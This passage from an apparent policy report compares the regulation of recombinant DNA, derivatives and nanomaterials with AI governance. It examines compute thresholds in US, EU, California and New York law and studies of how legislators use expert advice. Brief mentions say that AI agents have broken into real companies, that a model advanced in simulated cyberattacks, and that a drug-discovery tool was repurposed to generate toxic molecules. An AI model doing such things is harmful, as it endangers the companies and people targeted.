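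Scientists also lobbied hard against Kennedy's bill. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that 137 delegates to a conference that June signed a letter opposing it. Some objections concerned power more than safety. Kennedy wanted a national commission of 11 people, six of them non-biologists, and Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* quoted a critic who thought the bill also gave laypeople too much authority over local reviews. By October Kennedy had withdrawn his support for the bill, a reversal that The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credited to the scientists' campaign.

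The bill had also lost the provision some universities wanted most, which would have overridden local rules. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend some experiments, then allowed them in February 1977 under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Universities feared a different rule in every town, and the first federal bill, which Fredrickson's staff drafted, would mainly have overridden local rules. In April, a geneticist at the Stanford University School of Medicine (1977) wrote to Kennedy that the Senate version had apparently dropped or weakened this provision. That left scientists who already had to follow the NIH guidelines with little to gain from a statute.

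The guidelines probably made a law seem less urgent to members of Congress too. But a company that took no federal money could ignore them. In 1980 a senator proposed requiring such companies at least to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on that either.

### How NIH relaxed the guidelines

NIH's 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA research included no procedure for changing them. Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, considers this a bigger mistake than the guidelines' strictness, because proposals to revise them could look like attempts to break them. NIH added a procedure in December 1978, when it also relaxed many of the containment rules. It relaxed the rules twice more in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, the E. coli strain used in about 80 percent of all studies.

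Some scientists wanted NIH to go further and make the guidelines voluntary. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, proposed this with a colleague, and the advisory committee discussed their proposal in April 1981. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Scientists later found that many of the feared laboratory risks were greatly overestimated or did not exist, as the National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* put it. No epidemic followed after NIH relaxed the rules and far more laboratories took up the work. This is stronger evidence than a clean record under strict containment, which might have been due to the containment itself. In 1981, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) agreed that the early fears were mostly ill-founded but would not call the techniques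 "totally without risk", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*.

The caution should be judged by what people knew in 1975, when they had no firm basis for estimating the risks. Walters thinks the rules delayed the field by two or three years at most. Fredrickson was less comfortable with their effects, and wrote in his memoir that they had hampered efforts to find out how large the risks were. Neither man was a neutral judge, but both could be right. A temporary restriction was reasonable, but NIH could have done more to make sure it produced evidence.

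### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. For example, one company might agree to pay another a fixed rate of interest in exchange for a rate that moves with the market. In an over-the-counter derivative, the parties arrange the contract privately, outside a regulated exchange.

Unlike AISI, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had statutory power over part of an industry. In 1993 it exempted many private derivatives from most of its rules. On 7 May 1998, under its chair, Brooksley Born, it published a "concept release", *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), which asked the public whether that approach still made sense. Born explained in a CFTC press release (1998) that the market had changed substantially in a few years.

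The evidence about private derivatives was better than it had been for recombinant DNA. The market had grown very quickly, and some users had lost a lot of money, including the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, which lost more than $100 million in 1994. But the known losses had mostly hurt the companies that made the bets, and nobody could point to a case in which private derivatives had brought down a large part of the financial system.

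Other officials saw the CFTC's questions as the danger. On the day of the release, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission expressed "grave concerns" in *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998). They doubted that the CFTC had jurisdiction and said they were ready to seek legislation.

Opponents of the CFTC's study had a serious legal argument. At the time, futures contracts traded outside an exchange were generally illegal, and a court might refuse to enforce them. If the CFTC implied that private derivatives were futures, the losing side of an existing contract could try to walk away from it. Arthur Levitt testified for the SEC that his objections focused on this legal uncertainty. The uncertainty was a good reason for Congress to confirm that the contracts were valid, but a weak reason to stop the CFTC from examining the market,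 because Congress could have protected the contracts and still allowed the study.

The dispute was also about the CFTC's status relative to other agencies. InvestmentNews reported that Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, thought the CFTC had less expertise in finance than the agencies that opposed it. Congress considered bills to restrain the CFTC that summer. Born warned in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998) that one of the bills would prevent the agency from acting even in a market emergency.

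Within two months, in September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for a group of banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose derivatives contracts were based on sums totaling more than $1 trillion. In Kingdon's terms this was a focusing event, and it seemed to support Born. But in October Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on most private derivatives until the end of March 1999.

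The leaders of the congressional agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, also asked a group of senior financial regulators for a study. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, the committee chairman said they had done so because of the turmoil in the markets and the prospect that the CFTC might regulate derivatives on its own. Born left office in June 1999. In November the group, including her successor, unanimously recommended keeping most private derivatives between sophisticated parties outside the CFTC's control. The CFTC had thus endorsed nearly the opposite of what Born had been considering, and the main change inside the agency was its leadership. Congress largely followed the recommendation in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000.

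### The judgement after the financial crisis

In 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly collapsed, partly because it had used derivatives to guarantee other companies' mortgage investments without setting aside enough money to pay. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, concluded in 2011 that private derivatives had contributed significantly to it and called the 2000 act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis".

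Only the six Democratic appointees on the ten-member commission supported the report. Peter Wallison, one of the four dissenters, argued that AIG was an outlier and that the commission had no good evidence that derivatives had spread the crisis from one company to another.

Even on the majority's account, Born was right mainly about which market to examine. The concept release contained only questions, and the kind of derivative that ruined AIG was a small part of the market in 1998. The CFTC might have written weak rules, or strong ones aimed at the wrong contracts. But regulators would probably have known more about who owed what to whom if the CFTC had required companies to report their contracts. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC authority over most of this market and made reporting compulsory.

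### Engineered nanomaterials

Engineered nanomaterials are manufactured substances with at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. At this size, a familiar substance can become more reactive or reach parts of the body that larger particles cannot. In a small experiment published in 2008, Craig Poland and colleagues found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice. Officials knew much less about which nanomaterials companies were selling or how much of them workers breathed in.

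Congress passed a nanotechnology law in 2003, but it mainly organised and funded research. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA could already require companies to report on chemicals, and companies had to notify it before making a new one. In January 2008 EPA decided that a nanomaterial was not new if a chemical with the same molecular structure was already on its list. So a company that made very small particles of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, did not have to notify EPA, even though the particles' size was the reason for concern.

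In the same month, EPA started a voluntary reporting programme instead of using its power to require reports. Companies could send in information they already had, or join a more demanding part of the programme and produce new data.

EPA published interim results a year later. By December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to help produce new data. EPA compared the reports with public lists of products and estimated that about 90 percent of the different nanomaterials on the market were missing from the reports. In that estimate, nanotubes of two lengths can count as two materials. When EPA counted only the underlying chemicals, nearly two-thirds were missing.

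Many of the reports contained nothing about toxicity or exposure. EPA could not tell whether the companies that did not report had reassuring results, worrying ones or none. Companies had an obvious reason to withhold bad results, and little reason to pay for tests if they had no results. Even with a thousand reports from careful volunteers, EPA might not have known whether the other companies had worrying results.

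EPA used the 1976 act to make reporting compulsory in 2017, nine years after the voluntary programme began. By then its definition had proved useful for deciding what to ask about, but poor at separating dangerous materials from safe ones. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic, and found too little evidence to classify the others. Length, rigidity and durability, as well as size, seem to affect how dangerous a material is.

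### What the comparisons can show about AI

NIH's success with recombinant DNA shows that a government can enforce technical rules without a statute if it pays for most of the work and can threaten to withdraw the money. Private investors pay for most frontier AI development, so neither AISI nor CAISI can make a comparable threat. Governments could refuse to buy models from developers that do not cooperate, but a developer with many private customers might accept the lost sales.

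The good outcome with recombinant DNA is even harder to generalize to AI. Biologists could study the bacterial strain K-12 for years because it stayed much the same, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Recombinant DNA also caused no known epidemic while officials were deciding what to do, whereas AI agents have already broken into real companies. NIH's experience better supports the more modest conclusion that officials should write a revision procedure into the first version of a rule, since they will need one whether they overestimate or underestimate the risks.

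The derivatives case suggests that a legal mandate may not protect technical staff when more powerful departments reject their definition. Some of the opposition arose because the CFTC's legal powers meant that its questions alone could cast doubt on existing contracts. AISI can publish an alarming test result without changing anyone's legal position, which is one advantage of its weak mandate. The case does not show that a regulator who meets this much resistance is right, since officials who raise false alarms meet resistance too.

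EPA's experience is more relevant to reporting than to testing. When a developer voluntarily gives AISI access to a model, AISI can produce its own results, so it depends less on what the company discloses. There are also so few frontier developers that officials would notice if nine in ten didn't take part, but they would have more trouble noticing an unreported incident. A voluntary system for reporting AI accidents would closely resemble EPA's programme, because the companies with the most to report would have the most reason to stay out.

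All three comparisons share a selection problem because people remember unusual cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials warn about 100 new technologies and ten of the warnings prove correct. If historians remember eight of those ten but only one in twenty of the 90 false alarms, they will remember about 12 warnings, and nearly two-thirds of those will have been correct, compared with one in ten of all the warnings. Somebody who mostly remembers false alarms would instead underestimate how often warnings are correct.

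Few people outside finance would have heard of Born's concept release without the financial crisis ten years later. The recombinant DNA case is famous partly because scientists rarely stop their own experiments. Successful warnings are especially hard to find because when officials act early and prevent a disaster, their warning can look like a false alarm.

A fairer test would start from the warnings instead of the outcomes. For example, a researcher could check what became of every new hazard that OTA described in its reports during the 1980s. This would give a rough rate of false alarms for one careful group of advisers, though it would miss the hazards that OTA never noticed.

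## How did an amount of computing power become a legal definition?

In October 2023, a White House executive order required developers to report AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. It also told the Commerce Secretary to update that threshold regularly, avoiding a mistake in NIH's first recombinant DNA guidelines, which included no procedure for revision. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, but California lawmakers had already taken up the threshold. Two states have since put it into law without expressly giving any official the power to change it.

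### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform to train a model. Developers can estimate it before they start:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

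For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴. The table compares this model and two larger ones with the American threshold and the lower one in the European Union's AI Act.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over the EU's 10²⁵? | Over the US 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
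| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, which many recent models do not. If the largest model in the table used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵, well below the American threshold. The formula also covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage. Developers have to separately add the computation used in later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by getting scores for its attempts.

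People often confuse this total with a speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report from 2024, gave the American threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second. A staff analysis for state legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), made the same mistake about an earlier bill. President Biden's order did include a speed, but in a separate rule that required owners of computing clusters to report any that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at that theoretical maximum, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. The statutes correctly define the threshold as a total.

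### Where the two numbers came from

Biden set the American threshold in Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) published on 1 November. Much of the order asked agencies to write guidance, but this part was compulsory for companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of powerful models to report their training plans, security and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Secretary was to decide which models the rule covered, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, the rule would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

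The order does not explain either number, and the AP's report names nobody who proposed 10²⁶. Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at Hugging Face, told the AP only that the measure had emerged in "good faith" before the order. The 10²⁶ threshold was probably chosen to exceed the training compute of existing models. Some scholars had suggested 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ because they wanted a threshold above every model already in use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, reports that researchers estimated the training compute of GPT-4, then one of the largest models, at about a fifth of the threshold. In April 2024, Heim (2024) wrote in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶.

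The American threshold therefore separated models that people had some experience with from larger ones that nobody had tried. State senator Scott Wiener defended the same threshold in California on these grounds, telling the AP that developers had tested existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities. This was a sensible place to start in 2023, but nobody had found that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Developers were also likely to reach the threshold soon. Training compute for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a developer at GPT-4's level would get there in little more than a year.

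European negotiators were arguing about the same question in late 2023. *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, from RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, suggested starting at 10²⁴, a level that only seven models had passed. In a note on the negotiations, Google (2023) described problems with using size to approximate risk and wanted voluntary codes to settle which tests would bring a model within the rules. The final Act uses 10²⁵, which was low enough to include GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Several proposals at the time had called for a threshold at the level of current models, but it is unclear who first proposed 10²⁵.

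The two thresholds differ tenfold because the Europeans wanted rules for the most capable models already on the market, while the Americans wanted early notice of the next generation.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as Heim quotes it, a general-purpose model above the computing threshold "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". Its developer then has extra duties, including testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model as capable as those above it.

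### From a revoked order to state law

The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order it was based on before the rule took effect. By then Wiener had already used the number in SB 1047. The bill, introduced in February 2024, eventually covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. A new state body, called the Frontier Model Division in the law journal article and the Board of Frontier Models in the committee's analysis, could have updated the bill's scope. The names probably differ because the bill changed as it went through the legislature.

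Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected to its compute threshold, among other things, because it focused the bill on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law with the same threshold.

The new law almost certainly took its definition from Biden's executive order. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models whose training used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", which is the order's exact wording. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same words. The definition has outlasted the order, partly because legislators already had a usable sentence.

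The two states added a sentence to what they borrowed, so that computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications counts towards the total. Biden's order had left open whether it did.

Legislators also left out the separate threshold for biological models, which was a thousand times lower. Biden's officials had good reason to include it, because specialised models can be dangerous at a small fraction of the compute. Researchers once reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to make it seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons. But a biological threshold is hard to enforce, since an inspector would have to find out how much of the training data was biological and decide what share counts as "mainly". California's legislators acknowledged more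 generally in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

New York began with a more elaborate definition. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Such a model could fall under the act if its computing cost more than $5 million, as JD Supra explained. Hochul had negotiated changes with legislators before she signed, and she approved the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definition, which takes effect on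 1 January 2027, does not mention distillation.

### Why the states added a revenue test

Under SB 53, any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a short report when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it counts as a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments.

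Legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. A compute threshold partly protects these companies by itself, because training a very large model is expensive, but the protection weakens as computing gets cheaper.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $1.80 an hour, the price that Heim assumed in 2024 for one of Nvidia's leading chips. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $125 million. At that price, SB 1047's computing and cost tests would have covered nearly the same models. If the cost of computing halved, the training would cost about $62 million, and developers with much less money could reach the computing threshold. SB 1047's cost test would have excluded those developers, while SB 53 includes them but gives them lighter duties unless they have high revenue.

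The $500 million figure was a political compromise. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue test at $100 million, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among the changes legislators made to address opposition. Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the state later adopted a revenue test identical to California's, so companies no longer need to work out their status twice.

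But revenue measures what a company can afford, and a company with no revenue might be just as dangerous to the public. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors and spend $500 million of it on training before it sells anything. New York's original test would have counted it as a large developer. Under the amended act and SB 53, it would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model is. Investors have been willing to fund AI research for years without sales, though legislators may have judged that few such companies would exist.

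### What the threshold does well

Compute has an advantage over most other ways of identifying a risky model because developers know the number in advance. With the formula above, the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model can work out that it will cross the European threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, and decide whether crossing it is worth the extra duties. Advance warning also matters because some precautions have to begin before training ends. For example, a model can be stolen during training, so security improvements planned for just before release could come too late. An evaluation cannot provide this warning because testers need a model to test.

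Compute is also fairly easy for outsiders to check. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so they could confirm a developer's figure without seeing its code or data. A developer that cuts its training compute to escape a rule will usually get a worse model if it changes nothing else. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, told the AP that compute was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have".

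A model's compute total is easier to dispute when it is close to the legal threshold. Developers have no standard method for measuring training compute, and most published estimates count only the final round of pre-training. Suppose a company uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The usual estimate counts only the pre-training, which is just under the American threshold of 10²⁶. California's definition counts both, so the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The EU's AI Act counts still more, including computing used to generate artificial training data. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, considered the measure flawed and thought it unclear how the Commission would audit it.

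Some critics objected that the number would limit progress. The investor Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10²⁶ operations. Under Biden's order or SB 53, the developer could still train the model but would have to report on it. SB 1047 would have required more. Heim argues that a compute threshold should be used this way, to pick out models for closer examination, not to judge them. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the main drawback is some unnecessary paperwork and testing.

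This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers too many models, but it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which never trigger an examination.

### How compute and danger come apart

Dangerous models are more likely to fall below the line as developers learn to train them more efficiently. Research that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If that continued, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance after *t* months would be:

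*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) × (½)^(*t*/9)

If the computing power needed halves every nine months, it halves four times in three years. A level of performance that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ by October 2026, the same as the smallest model in the table, which is below both thresholds. The nine-month figure is an average from earlier models and may not hold for a particular skill such as hacking. At half that rate, the requirement would still have fallen to 2.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of the American threshold.

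Developers can also improve a model after pre-training with little additional compute. The article reports that many techniques, such as fine-tuning or better prompting, improve a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that some match an increase of more than 20 times. With a fivefold gain, the 400-billion-parameter model in the table could perform like one that took 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. California and New York count compute used in later training, but when a technique uses very little, counting it barely changes the total. Their approach works better for developers who use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

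None of these laws counts the computing done when someone uses a model. Many models do better on hard problems if they can work on them for longer. Claude Mythos Preview got further in AISI's simulated cyberattacks when it could use more tokens, even though its training compute stayed the same.

More compute does not always mean a better model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that GPT-5 probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. Ranking the two by compute would therefore probably have placed the less capable model higher. The comparison is uncertain because outsiders have to estimate these totals, and GPT-5 could still have exceeded a legal compute threshold even if it used less than GPT-4.5.

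SB 53's reporting duties apply to each model above the threshold. If a company trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and then a better one with 8 × 10²⁵, it would have to publish a transparency report for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. If the stronger model later caused a serious incident, the law would encourage but not require the company to report it. The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model individually, but neither state gave its officials a similar power.

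### A line that can be too high and too low

The Institute for Law & AI's article warns that governments have failed to update definitions of new technologies, and that some of those definitions became useless or even counterproductive. EPA's definition of a new chemical had this problem when companies began to sell nanomaterials, because the definition ignored particle size.

European critics think the same is happening to the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. In *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), the Brussels research centre CERRE argued that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and several governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. According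 to Pinsent Masons, the Commission has also looked for another measure of a model's generality and abilities that officials could apply "with relative ease".

The threshold can be too low and too high at the same time. As large training runs become routine, 10²⁵ covers more models that are no longer near the frontier and may be fairly harmless. As training becomes more efficient, it also misses more models that are as capable as those the negotiators had in mind. No single number can fix both problems, because raising it would reduce the first and worsen the second, while lowering it would do the opposite.

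Some researchers have proposed measuring "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms the way economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set the limit at 10²⁵ operations "at 2023 efficiency", for example. But someone would have to measure how much efficiency had improved, and the result would depend on which tasks they chose, so the law would lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive. The adjustment could also make the law too strict, since a given ability becomes less dangerous once people have better defences against it.

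Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Aguirre accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing. Hooker's criticism has become stronger as developers have relied more on methods other than large-scale pre-training. It is most persuasive against a law that uses compute alone and sets a threshold that is hard to change.

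### Who can change the number

| Measure | Compute line | Further test | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | None | Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but the Commission can add individual models | European Commission |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Computing cost above $100 million | A new state body |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature |
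| RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Probably only the legislature |

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power in response to opposition and instead asked the state's Department of Technology for annual recommendations. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can recommend updates and make rules to implement the state's act, but the text does not expressly allow the office to change the computing power threshold.

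There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with legislators, because the number determines which companies have legal duties, but legislation is slow. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months, that compute falls by a factor of about 2.5 in the year a bill takes to pass. An annual review is still better than none. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a study that found federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a fixed interval for doing so.

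California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. By law, it must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three. The department must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

The White House's June 2026 order has no compute threshold and relies instead on the NSA's classified cyber test. That test measures the danger more directly, but it does badly on California's criteria because a developer cannot know the result before training a model and the public cannot check it afterwards. If the department finds that 10²⁶ no longer identifies the right models, it will not easily be able to adopt the current federal approach as a replacement.

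## Do legislators take up what officials define?

Legislators in California and New York almost certainly took their compute threshold from a federal order, because the wording is nearly identical. In most cases, the influence is harder to identify. A legislator who proposes what an expert recommended may be following the expert, a lobbyist who wanted the same thing, or a colleague who had already drafted it. Political scientists have tested how legislators respond to experts, and anyone can compare the wording of recent bills with the official documents they draw on.

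### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or, as the control, background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one of the stories, which was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

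An office counted as engaged if someone clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better than expert information. The ethical messages did as well as the economic ones.

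These are relative increases. For example, if 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. Offices in better-resourced legislatures responded more, and so did those in states with little experience of AI law. Schiff and Schiff saw a dilemma in this, because the legislatures that most need information may be the least able to use it.

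Clicks measure attention, which is only the first step towards influence. The person clicking may be an assistant who never mentions the fact sheet to the legislator, and a legislator who reads it can still vote against everything in it. The sender was a think tank, and legislators might trust a government laboratory more, or less if the other party runs the government. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had reason to hold a view on AI.

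Researchers have found something similar in work on substance use. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials, each with about 6,000 to 11,000 emails. A better test of influence would look at what legislators do about a real bill. Adam Zelizer ran such a test in a Southern state legislature, as he explains in Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He randomly assigned legislators to receive information about bills and checked whether their positions changed. Nobody appears to have done this with a bill on frontier AI.

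### Whom legislators want to hear from

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff followed the emails with a survey. Of 7,355 state legislators, 129 replied, or about 2 percent, and none of them came from California or Texas. In a random sample of that size, chance could shift a result by about 9 percentage points either way. The larger problem is that legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than those who don't.

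The survey asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. Both parties ranked academics and think tanks second on average on the ethical and social effects of AI, and third on security and competitiveness. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Democrats seemed more willing to listen to the federal government, although the evidence for that difference was weak. The federal government was a single item on the list, so we can't tell what legislators thought of its technical staff.

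The legislators agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. About 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Even if an official persuades both parties that a risk is real, only one may want to do much about it.

Jacobson and her co-authors also studied four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a Republican legislator proposed requiring proof that software used to decide who stays in jail before trial was free of bias. Opponents disputed that there was a bias problem, so he dropped that requirement and kept one that made the software's workings public. The amended bill passed unanimously. The outside expert who did the most to draft it ran a trade association for bail insurers, who stood to lose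 business if courts used the software.

In Colorado, six academics supported a 2022 bill to restrict facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes. A year earlier, no academic testified on a bill about AI in insurance, which passed on party lines. The academics may have helped, but the insurance bill also faced more opposition. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for large exemptions, while only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill. The study covers only bills that passed, so it cannot show how often legislators hear from experts and then do nothing.

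### What agencies send to Congress

Officials may have more influence before there is a bill. Workman (2015), in *Problem Solving and the Supply of Information*, argued that federal agencies have the most influence before and during agenda-setting, because they look for problems, define them and pass information about them to Congress. In *Bureaucracy and Problem Solving* (Workman, 2015), he described Congress as "tuning" this supply of information, for instance by grouping issues differently or by making agencies compete to provide it. He drew on a dataset of 226,710 federal regulations.

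Workman, Shafran and Bark (2017) found in *Problem Definition and Information Provision by Federal Bureaucrats* that uncertainty in Congress about how to define a problem helped to explain which officials appeared at congressional hearings and how prominently. If they are right, Congress probably depends on officials more for AI than for most subjects.

This may not apply well to AI. An agency needs a statute before it can issue a binding regulation, so we can learn little from a dataset of regulations about an office like CAISI, which has no statute of its own. Legislators can also invite a witness to a hearing without adopting the witness's view. And the White House can also adjust how much information is released, as it did in June 2026 when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

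Schiff read 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, and used Kingdon's framework to sort their contents into problems, solutions and events that might prompt action. Ethics came up in 57 of the documents, but 96 percent of the events that officials mentioned concerned matters such as military rivalry, new technical achievements or industry's adoption of AI. The officials' detailed proposals were mostly for research funding, better access to data and training for workers.

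A member of Congress looking for a ready-made proposal in 2020 would have found plenty on research funding. Schiff did all the sorting himself. He worked mainly with executive-branch documents, so his study measures what officials supplied, not what legislators did with it.

Legislators who take up a problem may also only ask for further study. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, classified state AI bills and found that 61.7 percent would regulate something, while one in four would only create task forces, studies or reports. Legislators also find problems without officials' help. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, were the busiest area of state AI law in 2026, with more than 100 bills. CAISI had concentrated on very different dangers, such as cyberattacks.

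### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Four pieces of official work are specific enough to follow into bills.

| Official work | What legislators or ministers did with it | Latest stage reported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California expert report, June 2025 | SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | Clauses in state laws, including those of Colorado, Texas and Montana | Passed in 2024 and 2025 |
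| House AI task force report, December 2024, and CAISI's work | Bill to establish CAISI by statute | Approved in committee in June 2026 |
| The same | FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, under revision in November 2026 |
| AISI's testing and research | UK bill on the most powerful AI models | Promised in 2024, not introduced |
| The same | Possible AI incident reporting, linked to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Bill before the House of Lords in October 2026 |

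### California's expert report

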